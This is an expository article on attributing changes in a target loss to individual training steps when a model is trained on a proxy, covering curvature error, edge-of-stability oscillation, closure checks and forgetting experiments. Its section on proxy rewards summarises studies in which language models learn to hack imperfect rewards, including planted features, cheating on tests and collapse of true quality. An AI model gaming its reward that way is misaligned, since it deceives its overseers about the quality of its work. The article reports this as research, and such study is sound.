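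Batch noise probably explains why the measured error was about 25 times larger in the run without momentum. That run used a learning rate of 0.5, against 0.05 for the same network with momentum. The two runs eventually respond equally to a steady gradient, because a momentum of 0.9 multiplies its effect by ten. But if the noise in each batch is independent, the squared displacement it causes per step is about 19 times larger without momentum. The weights in that run also changed direction every 3.5 steps on average, compared with every 13.6 steps with momentum.

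Lan and colleagues kept halving the intervals until the error was small enough, so the Simpson column doesn't test the plain Simpson's rule. It does show that the first-order errors came from long steps over a curved loss, and that computing more gradients along the same segments can fix them.

### Oscillation

A large residual can persist through most of a run if the parameters bounce back and forth across a valley. Suppose T = P = ½λx², where λ is the curvature, and training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The gradient is λx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. The first-order term for the change in T over a step is −ηλ²x², and the true change is that amount times (1 − ηλ/2).

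For ηλ = 0.1, the first-order term is about 5% too large. For ηλ = 1, the step lands at the minimum, and the loss falls by half the estimate. For ηλ = 2, each step takes x to −x, so the loss doesn't change, but the first-order term is −2λx². For example, if η = 0.01, λ = 200 and x = 0.1, the loss stays at 1 while each first-order term is −4, so the terms sum to −400 after 100 steps. Above ηλ = 2, the loss rises, but the first-order term is still negative.

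Neural networks spend much of their training near this threshold. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers around that value, a regime known as the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, trained by gradient descent on the full training set with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until they raised the loss.

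On a purely quadratic loss, the swings would grow for ever. Here the sharpness dropped below the threshold and the swings shrank, after which the cycle repeated. To explain this, let u be the sharpest direction, S the sharpness, and x the distance along u from the centre of the oscillation w. The gradient of the loss L at the displaced point is

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term pushes the weights back across the valley. The last term makes each step reduce the sharpness by an amount that grows with the square of the swing.

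For plain gradient descent on a single loss, the first-order term is −η times the squared length of the gradient. *Edge Flow* (2026), which models training at the edge of stability, reports that oscillation dominates the size of the gradient there. Most of the loss decrease predicted by the first-order terms then comes from movement across the loss valley, which the next step undoes.

A lower learning rate can avoid the oscillation, but it changes the run. According to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), gradient descent follows the path it would take with infinitely small steps until the sharpness reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and leaves that path shortly afterwards. Rerunning training with tiny steps may therefore give accurate first-order terms for a path that the original run did not take.

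If the target differs from the proxy, the error depends on the target's curvature along the direction in which the proxy's curvature causes oscillation. Suppose that the target loss is T = gx + ½μx² and that a step takes x to −x. The true change is −2gx, but the first-order term is −2gx − 2μx². If the next step returns to x, the true change over both steps is zero, while the first-order terms sum to −4μx². This sum is a false fall in the target loss if μ is positive and a false rise if μ is negative.

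### Averaging the trajectory

Ghosh and colleagues avoid most of this error by computing the first-order terms along a smoothed trajectory. They use an exponential moving average,

θ̄ₜ₊₁ = αθ̄ₜ + (1 − α)θₜ₊₁,

where α is close to 1. If a parameter alternates between x and −x, its average alternates too, but with a swing of only (1 − α)/(1 + α) times x. For α = 0.98 this is about 1% of the original swing. The residual depends on the square of the displacement, so it shrinks by a factor of nearly 10,000.

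In their language-model experiments, Ghosh and colleagues raised α from 0.98 to 0.9995 early in the run, which lengthened the averaging window from about 50 steps to 2,000. They computed first-order terms only for every second point on the smoothed path at first, and later for every tenth. For small Llama-style transformers trained with Adam, the sum of these terms was almost indistinguishable from the loss measured along the smoothed path. The two also agreed for transformers trained with Muon, an optimiser that evens out update sizes across directions, and for a two-layer image classifier trained with SGD. The error grew when they reduced Adam's β₁, which controls how much it averages past gradients, probably because the updates became more jittery.

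This accuracy matters because their top-k split divides the first-order terms, so curvature error would distort it. Take one weight matrix with gradient G and displacement D. Its first-order term is the sum of the entries of G, each multiplied by the matching entry of D. This equals the sum of the eigenvalues of

½(GᵀD + DᵀG).

Each eigenvalue is the credit of one direction. Ghosh and colleagues rank the directions by the absolute size of their eigenvalues, add up the largest k, and call the rest the residual loss, which is the credit of the remaining directions and not an estimation error. They then sum over layers and time. They choose the directions again at each step, so the top 60 are not a fixed set throughout training.

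With Adam, the top 60 directions contributed nearly the same amount to the fall in loss at every width, but with Muon this held only for about the top 10. Beyond those 10, a fixed number of directions accounted for less of the fall in wider networks, even though the total fall was larger. Muon seems to spread its progress over more directions.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the same split to individual images in the two-layer classifier. For most images, a few top directions accounted for most of the change in loss. They called these images easy, and those where lower-ranked directions contributed more hard. The best learning rate hardly changed with width for the easiest quarter of the images, but shifted noticeably for the hardest 5%. They caution that a learning rate tuned on a small model could therefore work poorly for a large one if the target consists mainly of hard examples.

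The smoothed account describes a path that training didn't take. Its displacements are mixtures of past ones:

θ̄ₜ₊₁ − θ̄ₜ = (1 − α)(δₜ + αδₜ₋₁ + α²δₜ₋₂ + …).

A single harmful step therefore shows up as a small contribution to many later steps. With a window of 2,000 steps, we can't tell from the account which step caused a change.

The loss at the end of the smoothed path may also differ from the loss of the model that someone actually uses. If the average starts at θ₀, the exact relation is

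T(θ_N) − T(θ₀) = [T(θ̄_N) − T(θ₀)] + [T(θ_N) − T(θ̄_N)].

The last bracket can be computed with only two loss evaluations, and a complete account should list it separately. It was small in the transformer run that Ghosh and colleagues plot over time, but it can be larger at the edge of stability. If one direction has curvature 2/η and oscillates with average squared displacement σ² from the centre, the real loss is on average σ²/η higher than the loss at the centre.

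Averaging doesn't remove the lasting effects of oscillation. Cohen and colleagues model the averaged path of gradient descent with a differential equation called the central flow. With one oscillating direction, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

The dot product with ∇L splits the change in loss along this path into two parts:

dL/dt = −η∇L·∇L − ½ησ²∇L·∇S.

The gradient part always lowers the loss. At the edge of stability, moving downhill tends to raise the sharpness, so ∇L·∇S is negative and the oscillation part slows the decrease in loss. It never turns the decrease into an increase, because the flow sets σ² to hold the sharpness at 2/η, which removes from the step only the movement that would raise the sharpness.

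The derivation is informal, but in experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the central flow stayed close to the real weights long after the path with infinitely small steps had diverged from them. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) supports the approach by deriving the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. The flow is less accurate when oscillation begins. In an image classifier trained on 1,000 examples, *Edge Flow* reproduced an overshoot that the central flow missed. Cohen and colleagues cover only training on the full dataset and leave a version for random batches as an open question.

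### Gaps between checkpoints

Checkpoints k steps apart give only the total displacement over those k steps. If the steps all point the same way, the displacement is k times as long, and the first-order residual for each gap is about k² times that of a single step. There are 1/k as many gaps, so the total error grows roughly in proportion to k.

Wider checkpoint spacing can reduce the error when steps alternate in direction. In the example with λ = 200, checkpoints two steps apart are at the same point, so the first-order term is correctly 0. A first-order sum can therefore match the measured total better with fewer checkpoints, but it gives less information about the steps between them.

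Better integration rules remove curvature error along the chord, the straight line between two checkpoints, but they don't recover the path that training took. In the two-move example, applying Simpson's rule to smaller and smaller pieces of the chord would keep giving x a credit of −0.25, whatever route training had taken.

Falls and rises in the target loss between two checkpoints also cancel. If only the first and last checkpoints of the four-step run are saved, the measured change is an improvement of 0.117, even though the loss fell by 0.5 and then rose by 0.383. Evaluating T at points along the chord wouldn't reliably reveal the fall and rise in a larger model, since the chord may cross regions that training avoided.

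If the loss is convex along the straight line between two checkpoints, meaning that its slope never decreases along the way, then the first-order term computed with the gradient at the start is a lower bound on the true change. The same term computed with the gradient at the end is an upper bound. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite evidence that the loss is convex between late checkpoints with similar capabilities. These bounds apply to the total change between checkpoints, not to each parameter's share.

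Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked their 40-million-parameter language model every 200 steps in a run of 14,000. They say they used intervals of 20 steps for the addition model, although their list of settings gives 5. They saved checkpoints as often as their computing budget allowed. Public releases such as Pythia have gaps of 1,000 steps for most of the run. In the addition task, the second-order term had little effect, which suggests that curvature along the tracked directions caused little error. But that test compares two approximations at the same checkpoints, so it can't detect movement that the checkpoints missed.

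### Gradients from the training batch

Better integration doesn't remove the bias that comes from reusing the gradient of the batch that produced the update, as Synaptic Intelligence does. Summed over all parameters, this bias depends on the number of examples in the batch, B. Let g be the gradient over the whole training set and Σ the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. The average squared length of the batch gradient is

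|g|² + tr(Σ)/B,

where tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the parameters' gradients. Under plain gradient descent, the first-order term with the batch gradient averages −η(|g|² + tr(Σ)/B), when it should average −η|g|².

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each one's gradient has a mean of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.01 across examples. Then |g|² = 0.25 and tr(Σ) = 100. With a batch of 100 examples, noise adds an average of 100/100 = 1 to the estimate of |g|², so the credit is five times its true value. Reducing this ratio requires a larger batch; a smaller learning rate leaves it unchanged.

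If the gradient comes from the same batch as the update, Simpson's rule only gives an accurate change in the loss on that batch. Every step uses a new batch, so these changes don't add up to the change in any single loss. Taking the gradient on a separate batch or on held-out target data avoids the bias from reusing the training batch. If the target data includes examples from the current training batch, the target and training gradients share some noise, which can bias the estimate again.

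### A practical closure check

A closure check is cheap, and its result is most informative when it covers each gap as well as the whole run. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the target. Use the same evaluation examples at every checkpoint, switch off random components such as dropout, and compute the losses with at least 32-bit numbers. Near a loss of 2, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can't distinguish values closer than about 0.016.
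2. Evaluate T at every available checkpoint, and compute the gradients on the same examples. Sampling noise then affects the measured change and the estimate in the same way, instead of adding to the residual.
3. For each gap, subtract the sum of the estimated shares from the measured change. Report the net residual for the run and also the sum of the absolute residuals, since positive and negative errors can cancel.
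4. Compare the residuals with the sum of the absolute changes in T. A percentage of the net change is useless when the net change is near zero. In the four-step example run to convergence, the first-order residual is 2/3 and the net change is 0, but T fell by 0.5 and then rose by 0.5, so the residual is 67% of the movement.
5. Cut each gap into smaller pieces and repeat. If halving the pieces reduces the residual by the factor expected for the rule, curvature was probably the cause. If the residual barely changes, the likely causes are batch reuse, a jump in the loss, or state that the account has left out.

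How large a residual is acceptable depends on the comparison being made. In the forgetting run by Ruscio and colleagues, the residual was about a fifth of the measured rise in loss, too small to reverse the conclusion about which part of the update raised the loss. A residual of that relative size would not allow a reliable comparison between two parts whose credits differ by only a few per cent.

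Passing the check doesn't prove that the shares are right. Let T = ½x² − ½y², and let one step move both parameters from 0 to 1. The total change is 0. The gradient at the start is also 0, so both first-order shares are 0 and the check passes. But T is a function of x plus a function of y, so the true shares are +½ for x and −½ for y, whatever the path. The curvature errors in the two first-order shares are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the sum.

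Rescaling can also make inaccurate step estimates pass the check that they sum to the total change in loss. Multiplying every first-order term in the four-step run by 0.15 gives −0.15, 0, +0.0188 and +0.0141, which add up to the correct −0.1172. But the rescaled terms greatly understate both the early benefit and the later harm, and the term for step 2 is still zero even though the loss rose at that step.

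A stricter test is to check whether each share, not just the sum, settles as the gaps are divided into smaller pieces. In the example with x² and y², the trapezoid rule immediately changes the shares from 0 and 0 to +½ and −½, and further subdivision doesn't change them. If the shares settle, the numerical integration is probably accurate for the chosen path. But when that path is a straight line between distant checkpoints, only more frequent checkpoints can show whether the shares are the same along the path training actually took.

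## What does a step-by-step account show about training on a proxy?

A step-by-step account of training on a proxy can show when the target loss stopped falling and suggest which part of the update raised it. It is less reliable for measuring how much harm each step did. The harm from a small sideways movement depends on how far the parameters have already drifted, so the account can attribute very different amounts of harm to identical steps.

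### One gradient step on the proxy

Plain gradient descent on the proxy moves the parameters by −η∇P. Substituting this displacement into the second-order expansion of T gives

T(θ − η∇P) − T(θ) ≈ −η∇T·∇P + ½η²∇PᵀH_T∇P,

where H_T is the Hessian of the target loss. If T curves upwards along the step, the second term is positive, and the step lowers the target only if the gradients agree (their dot product is positive) and

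η < 2∇T·∇P / (∇PᵀH_T∇P).

A longer step overshoots and raises the target loss T even when the proxy and target gradients agree. If T curves downwards along the step, a long enough step can lower T even when the gradients conflict.

The formula is exact for the four-step run because T is quadratic with a curvature of 1. The two gradients have the same sign whenever x is below 1, but with η = 0.5 a step lowers T only if it starts below x = 2/3. For example, a step from 0.8 lands at 1.4 and raises T from 0.02 to 0.08. With η = 0.1 the limit is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the steps get shorter. The point at which training starts to harm the target therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on the two losses. In the four-step run, the harm started after the first step, which can't be seen from the net change in T alone.

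To see why a useful proxy can turn harmful late in training, write P = T + E, where E is the proxy's error. Then

∇T·∇P = |∇T|² + ∇T·∇E.

The |∇T|² term is never negative, so its contribution never raises T. Near a minimum of T, it shrinks with the square of the gradient's length, while ∇T·∇E shrinks only in proportion to that length. The error therefore has more influence as training approaches the minimum. In the four-step run, E = 1.5 − x, which pushes x to the right with constant force. This push lowers T until x = 1 and raises it afterwards.

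A large error in a proxy is harmless if the error's gradient is zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on training against imperfect rewards, gives the example of a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the ranking of outputs is correct, so picking the best of many outputs by this proxy can't systematically lower the true reward.

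For other optimisers, the displacement δ replaces −η∇P, and a positive dot product between the two gradients no longer guarantees that T falls, even for tiny steps. Let ∇P = (3, 1) and ∇T = (1, −2). Their dot product is 1, so a small gradient step on P lowers T. But an optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount, as Adam does at its first step, moves along (−1, −1). The dot product of that direction with ∇T is +1, so T rises.

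### What an average cosine leaves out

The first-order term for a gradient step also equals −η times the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. Researchers often report only the cosine. *GRACE* uses it to compare step directions with less influence from gradient length. *AlignedHPO* (2026), which tunes a training loss's settings to improve validation performance, considers it because the dot product rewards longer training gradients. These are good reasons to use the cosine for comparing directions, but the change in target loss also depends on the gradients' lengths.

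Suppose nine steps each have a cosine of +0.2 and gradient lengths whose product is 1, and a tenth step has a cosine of −0.3 and a product of 10. The average cosine is +0.15, which suggests the proxy helps. But the first-order terms sum to −η(1.8 − 3) = +1.2η, so the target loss rises. The four-step run has the opposite mismatch. Its cosines are +1, undefined (because ∇T = 0), −1 and −1. The three defined values average −1/3, yet the target loss ends lower than it began.

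An average also hides changes of sign. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) measured the cosine between the gradients of two objectives on the same part of a model, every 100 updates in runs of 10,000. The average cosines were 0.021 to 0.038, but 34% to 41% of the readings were negative. These averages are compatible with either a net rise or a net fall in loss, depending on how large the gradients were when they conflicted.

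A small cosine can be more than noise, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 over all of a language model's parameters, even where correlations were significant. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, some 200 times smaller. This comparison exaggerates how unusual 0.006 is, because gradients aren't spread evenly over all directions. Still, a cosine this close to zero can matter when it recurs for thousands of steps.

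The learning rate and the curvature can also stop alignment from predicting results. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used GPT2-Small to predict which datasets would suit the larger GPT2-Large. At some learning rates, the small model's actual validation losses no longer ranked the datasets correctly, but the sum of its first-order terms still correlated strongly with the larger model's results. The longer steps had changed the losses in ways that the first-order terms left out.

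A first-order reading at the start of training can also mislead because a full pass through the data can take the model out of the region where the gradient is accurate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It measures the gradient of a behavioural score, the margin, at the original weights. The cosine between this gradient and the first training step on insecure code was five to seven times as large as its cosine with the complete weight changes that made models misaligned. The cosine was larger still for a first step on ordinary chat, so ranking the two datasets by their first steps would have made the chat look more dangerous. The paper therefore treats the first-order reading as a claim about the first step only.

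When the gradients are at right angles, the first-order term is zero. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which analyses how one step on a training loss affects a different measure used at test time, describes training in this case as wasted effort for the target. That's right to first order, but the curvature term remains, and repeated steps in such a direction can raise the target loss substantially.

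### Small drifts that add up

Suppose the target loss contains a term ½y², and each proxy step increases y by 0.01. Training starts at y = 0, where the term's gradient is zero, so the first step is orthogonal to it. After 100 steps, y is 1 and the term has added 0.5 to the target loss.

The cost charged to step k is

½(0.01k)² − ½(0.01(k − 1))² = 0.00005(2k − 1).

The step-by-step account attributes a loss increase of 0.00005 to the first step and 0.00995 to the last, 199 times as much, although both moved y by the same amount. The last step raised the loss more only because it started further from y = 0. If the order of the steps were reversed, each position in the sequence would still receive the same amount. The Shapley value would attribute 0.005 to every step.

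Testing each of the 100 steps separately from the starting point would show an increase in target loss of 0.00005 per step, or 0.005 in total, which is 1% of the true increase. The other 99% comes from interactions between steps, which this test can't detect because it applies only one step at a time. There are 4,950 pairs of steps, and each pair adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for a total of 0.495.

The added target loss grows with the square of the accumulated drift, so it depends on whether the sideways movements have a common direction. The table compares three patterns in which every movement has length 0.01.

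| Pattern of movements | Cost after 100 steps | Cost after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same way | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Random direction each time (average) | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Alternating back and forth | 0 | 0 |

The increase in target loss grows with the square of the number of steps when drift is consistent, but only in proportion to the number of steps when drift is random, because most of the interactions between steps cancel. Small misalignments therefore add up much faster when they are systematic, for example because the proxy always rewards slightly longer answers, than when they come from batch noise.

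For the per-step increases to grow, the target loss must also curve upwards in the direction of the drift. If it contained 0.5y instead of ½y², the total increase after 100 steps would still be 0.5, but every step would add 0.005. The proxy must also fail to pull the parameters back. If the proxy also penalised large y to some extent, each step might first shrink y by a tenth and then add the drift of 0.01. In that case y would settle at 0.1, and the drift would never add more than 0.005 to the target loss, however long training lasted.

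The same mechanism can produce a turning point even if every training step is the same. Suppose each step also makes real progress that lowers the target loss by 0.002. Drift raises the target loss by 0.00195 at step 20 and by 0.00205 at step 21, so the target loss falls for the first 20 steps and rises from then on. By step 40 the whole gain has gone, and by step 100 the target loss is 0.3 above its starting value. An investigator who looked for something unusual at step 21 would find nothing, because that step is no different from the others.

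### Old answers lost while learning a new task

In the forgetting experiments by Ruscio and colleagues, the proxy is the loss on a new task (news topics) and the target is the loss on an old one (sentiment). They used three model families, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B, and trained each model with Adam for 600 updates on the old task, then 128 on the new one. Adam kept its stored gradients when the task changed. Three random seeds per family and two choices of answer words gave 18 runs. The new task reused the old answer words in the "shared" condition and had different ones in the "disjoint" condition.

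They split the target loss itself before splitting the updates. A model gives each possible next token a probability, so the probability of the correct old answer is the probability of giving any old answer, times the probability of choosing the correct one among them. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum:

old-task loss = confusion + leakage.

Confusion is the loss from choosing the wrong answer among the old ones. Leakage is the loss from giving an answer outside the old set. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct old answer and 0.3 to the wrong one, and after more training assigns them 0.08 and 0.02. Confusion falls from 0.41 to 0.22 nats because the correct answer is now four times as likely as the wrong one, up from twice as likely. Leakage rises from 0.11 to 2.30 nats, so the total loss rises from 0.51 to 2.53 nats.

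Leakage rose in all 18 runs, and confusion fell in 16 of them. After training with disjoint answer words, the three Pythia models never gave the correct old answer as their most likely token. But when restricted to the old answers, they chose correctly for 63%, 78% and 81% of the texts. In two SmolLM2 runs, confusion fell so much that the total old-task loss improved, so an account of the total alone would have missed the rise in leakage.

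Ruscio and colleagues could split each update into momentum history and current gradient because Adam adds 0.1 times the new gradient to 0.9 times its running average of past gradients, then rescales the result for each parameter. The rescaling multiplies both parts by the same factors, so the rescaled parts add up to the displacement. Only the current part is a step on the current proxy gradient. The history comes from proxy gradients computed at earlier parameter values, so it can raise the target loss while the current part lowers it.

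The table gives the credits for leakage, in nats, for six of the 13 runs analysed this way. The credits have the same signs in the other seven.

| Model, seed and answer words | History | Current gradient | Residual | Measured rise in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 61, disjoint | +11.183 | −2.709 | +2.062 | +10.536 |
| Qwen3, 62, shared | +2.326 | −2.198 | +1.123 | +1.250 |
| Pythia, 51, disjoint | +4.591 | −0.675 | +0.624 | +4.540 |
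| Pythia, 52, shared | +0.667 | −1.131 | +0.599 | +0.136 |
| SmolLM2, 52, disjoint | +1.859 | −0.195 | +0.214 | +1.878 |
| SmolLM2, 51, shared | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.039 | +0.045 |

In the fourth row, the first-order credits sum to −0.464, which predicts that the model would give old answers more often. But the residual of +0.599 outweighed them, and leakage rose by 0.136. The credits also have the wrong sign in the run with seed 51 and shared answers, where they sum to −0.049 and leakage rose by 0.084. In the second row, the credits have the right sign but account for only about a tenth of the rise.

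The finding that the two parts work against each other is more reliable than these totals. The residual was positive in all 13 runs, but even if all of it belonged to the current gradient, that gradient's total would still be negative in every run except the SmolLM2 run in the fifth row. The finding could still be wrong if the residual is the sum of large contributions of opposite sign from the two parts, which the totals can't rule out.

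The harmful part of the history came from gradients of the new task that were at least five updates old. Gradients 5 to 16 updates old and those 17 or more updates old each had positive totals in all 13 runs, while the four most recent had a negative total in 12. In the Pythia run with seed 51 and disjoint answers, the totals were −0.649 for the four most recent, +3.382 for those 5 to 16 updates old, +1.841 for older ones, and +0.017 for gradients left over from the old task. This split shows which gradients supplied the harmful movement, but it doesn't separate a gradient's age from everything else that differs between early and late gradients, and Ruscio and colleagues don't conclude that age itself causes the harm.

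Changes in the angle between the history and the target gradient made up 77% to 84% of the variation in the history's credit for the total old-task loss from one update to the next. Changes in their lengths made up the rest. The target gradient hardly turned in the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, with a typical cosine of 0.998 or more between consecutive updates. The history turned much faster, with a typical cosine of about 0.90. In these runs, the cosine between the history and the target gradient, recorded at every step, would have followed most of the variation in credit, although its average still couldn't give the total.

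Ruscio and colleagues sampled 96 updates evenly from the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs and integrated the gradient along each one to see how well the first-order terms describe individual updates. They computed the change in total old-task loss on test texts, and the calculations passed the numerical checks for 87 updates. Nineteen of the 87 raised the loss by more than 0.05 nats, and in 17 of those the first-order term was positive and at least as large as the residual. In the other two, both from update 9 of runs with the same Pythia seed, upward curvature along the history made the rise considerably larger. None of the checked updates had both a favourable first-order term and a large rise in loss.

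First-order terms explain most large increases in single updates but can give the wrong sign for the change in loss over a whole run. The residual of 0.599 in the fourth row of the table averages about 0.005 per update, which hardly matters for an update that raises the loss by 0.05 or more. But the errors mostly have the same sign, so they accumulate over 128 updates, while the credits of the history and the current gradient largely cancel.

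The effect of an update on the loss can reverse partway through the update. In a separate experiment, models learned to associate numbered objects with the colours red and blue, then learned a second set of associations. Across 24 runs, 421 updates raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats, and 4 of these had a negative first-order term. In one of the 4, from the language model OLMo-1B, both the history and the current gradient initially pointed towards a lower loss, with a combined first-order term of −0.130, but the loss rose by 0.288. Integrating along the update changed the history's credit from −0.089 to +0.310. The history was therefore the main cause of the rise, although a first-order account would have credited it with lowering the loss.

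The first-order term describes the current update better than it predicts the next one. In Pythia runs with Adam, Ruscio and colleagues ranked updates by this term and checked whether the harmful ones came top. They scored the ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful update ranks above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The term scored 0.987 for the same update and 0.919 for the next. The latest measured change in validation loss, which doesn't require the gradient of the target, scored 0.921 for the next update. With plain SGD, which has no momentum, the two forecasts scored 0.386 and 0.388, worse than guessing, probably because a recovery tended to follow a harmful update.

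The experiments cover classification with one-token answers, one order of tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, except for OLMo-1B in the colour experiment. Ruscio and colleagues say they haven't tested open-ended writing. The runs aren't fully independent, because pairs share a starting model and seeds can share texts. The researchers calculated the credits on only 32 test texts, which particularly affected the results for confusion. It rose on that subset in three Qwen runs but fell on the full set of 128 texts in all six. Among all the sampled updates, including some chosen because the loss had risen, 48 of 252 calculations for Pythia and SmolLM2 failed at least one numerical check, all of them from Pythia. Only one update was sampled evenly from each Qwen run. The proportion 17 out of 19 is therefore a rough guide to how often first-order terms suffice. The credits describe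 what the history contributed along the path that training took, while the reset experiments address whether removing it would have helped.

### Target curves when training optimises a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so harm to the target appears as a fall in the target reward. The true quality of an answer is often too expensive to measure throughout training, but some experiments record a more trusted score that training never uses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce the score from a stronger one. Their curves, which show the proxy reward rising while the target reward rises and then falls, became the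 usual illustration of over-optimisation.

Recent experiments have found other shapes as well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on a proxy with a known error, of the kind E above. A larger model acted as judge, and its ordinary score was the clean reward. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer had a planted feature, such as particular words or praise for itself, and the model trained on the sum. Every change in the proxy therefore splits exactly into the change in the clean reward plus half the change in how often the feature appears. If the feature spreads from 10% to 90% of answers, it alone adds 0.4 to the proxy reward, which could hide a fall of almost 0.4 in the clean reward.

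The model learned to exploit the feature in six of eight settings. In those six, the clean reward stopped rising or fell while the proxy reward kept rising. In the other two, the model never exploited the feature, possibly because it was too rare in the model's answers. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and it began earlier when the feature was correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. In the instruction-following task, for example, it began at step 116 for particular words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. Training thus first reinforces the features that initially agree with the target, although six runs are few for a general rule.

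The timing of a turning point also depends on how it is defined. Wang, Hao and colleagues counted exploitation as starting when there was both a gap between the two rewards and a high frequency of the feature among high-scoring answers. Across 12 sets of thresholds, the start of exploitation in one run ranged from step 301 to step 443. The target may not have begun to fall at that point, because the gap can widen while the clean reward stays flat.

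The final effects varied too. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained on the clean reward scored 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words still raised the score slightly, to 44.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The run with the word bonus resembles the four-step run, because it ended better than it started but worse than it could have. The clean reward is also a judge's score, and may have errors that the planted feature doesn't reveal.

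*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) recorded a much sharper fall. The proportion of answers passing the proxy test rose to 0.86, while the proportion passing a stricter test peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Before outright cheating became dominant, a growing number of honest solutions passed the proxy test but only partly met the stricter one. The fall therefore began gradually, which the proxy curve didn't show.

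The harm can also begin almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, while its average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. The first drop is only five questions and could be chance. The harm by the end of training isn't in doubt, because on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

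Training on an imperfect proxy doesn't always do harm. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used the true reward only for monitoring, and only two of eight standard models learned to exploit the proxy. Models that had first trained on some examples of cheating all learned to exploit it within 100 steps, so whether a proxy does harm can depend on the model's starting point. It also depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors about the best answers. A proxy that misjudges only those would cause little trouble until the model writes many of them, which is another reason the target loss may start to rise only late in training.

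*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compares a target curve directly with a first-order account. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. The same model, prompted as a grader, supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. Training on the proxy raised the expert's scores at first, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. The best checkpoint gained only about 3 points, 8% of the gain from training on the expert's scores. The turning point differed considerably between runs with the same data but different random seeds, so finding it in one run doesn't give a safe stopping time for the next.

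The expert's scores were also too noisy to measure the change at every step. Grading the same story repeatedly gave scores with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging over 100 stories still leaves an error of nearly half a point from this source alone, whereas a gain of 3 points over a hundred steps or more averages at most 0.03 points per step. Ye and Benton checked the expert's score every 50 to 100 steps instead.

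To estimate the changes within those gaps, Ye and Benton multiplied the gradient of the expert reward by each update and summed the results. The sum failed the closure check badly, nearly always predicting an improvement even while the measured expert reward was falling. Around step 560 it predicted a fall, but one much smaller than the measured fall. They suggest that rewards in these tasks can collapse far more suddenly than they rise, because a model may start to ramble or become incoherent. A linear estimate would miss such a collapse.

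Shared sampling noise may also have contributed. Ye and Benton describe calculating the expert gradient by replacing the proxy's rewards with the expert's in the training gradient, which suggests that both gradients came from the same sampled stories. If so, the shared noise would make the gradients seem to agree more than they do, because the two graders' scores were positively correlated at the start. Reusing the training batch exaggerates a fall in training loss in the same way. Calculating the expert gradient on separate stories would remove this bias but would still miss a sudden collapse.

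## Does a step's credit predict what leaving it out would do?

A step's credit poorly predicts what would happen if training skipped that step, unless the step is near the end of the run. Credit measures only how much the target loss changed during that step. Skipping the step also changes the parameters that every later step starts from, and therefore the updates those steps make. Some of these changed updates compensate for the missing step, while others amplify the difference.

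The leave-out effect of a step is the original run's final target loss minus that of a rerun without the step. Like credit, it is positive if the step did harm and negative if it helped. The definition also works for a training example, a layer or a part of the optimiser.

### Skipping one step of four

In the four-step run, each update moves x half the remaining distance to 2. A rerun that skips any one update makes three such moves and ends at x = 1.75, where the target loss is 0.28125. The full run ends with a target loss of 0.3828, so every step has a leave-out effect of +0.1016. That includes the first step, which had a credit of −0.5 and was the only one that lowered the target loss.

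The third column of the table shows a simpler kind of omission, which subtracts the step's displacement and keeps the other displacements as recorded.

| Step | Credit | Leave-out effect, other displacements fixed | Leave-out effect, training rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.375 | +0.1016 |
| 2 | +0.125 | +0.3125 | +0.1016 |
| 3 | +0.1563 | +0.1875 | +0.1016 |
| 4 | +0.1016 | +0.1016 | +0.1016 |
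| Sum | −0.1172 | +0.9766 | +0.4063 |

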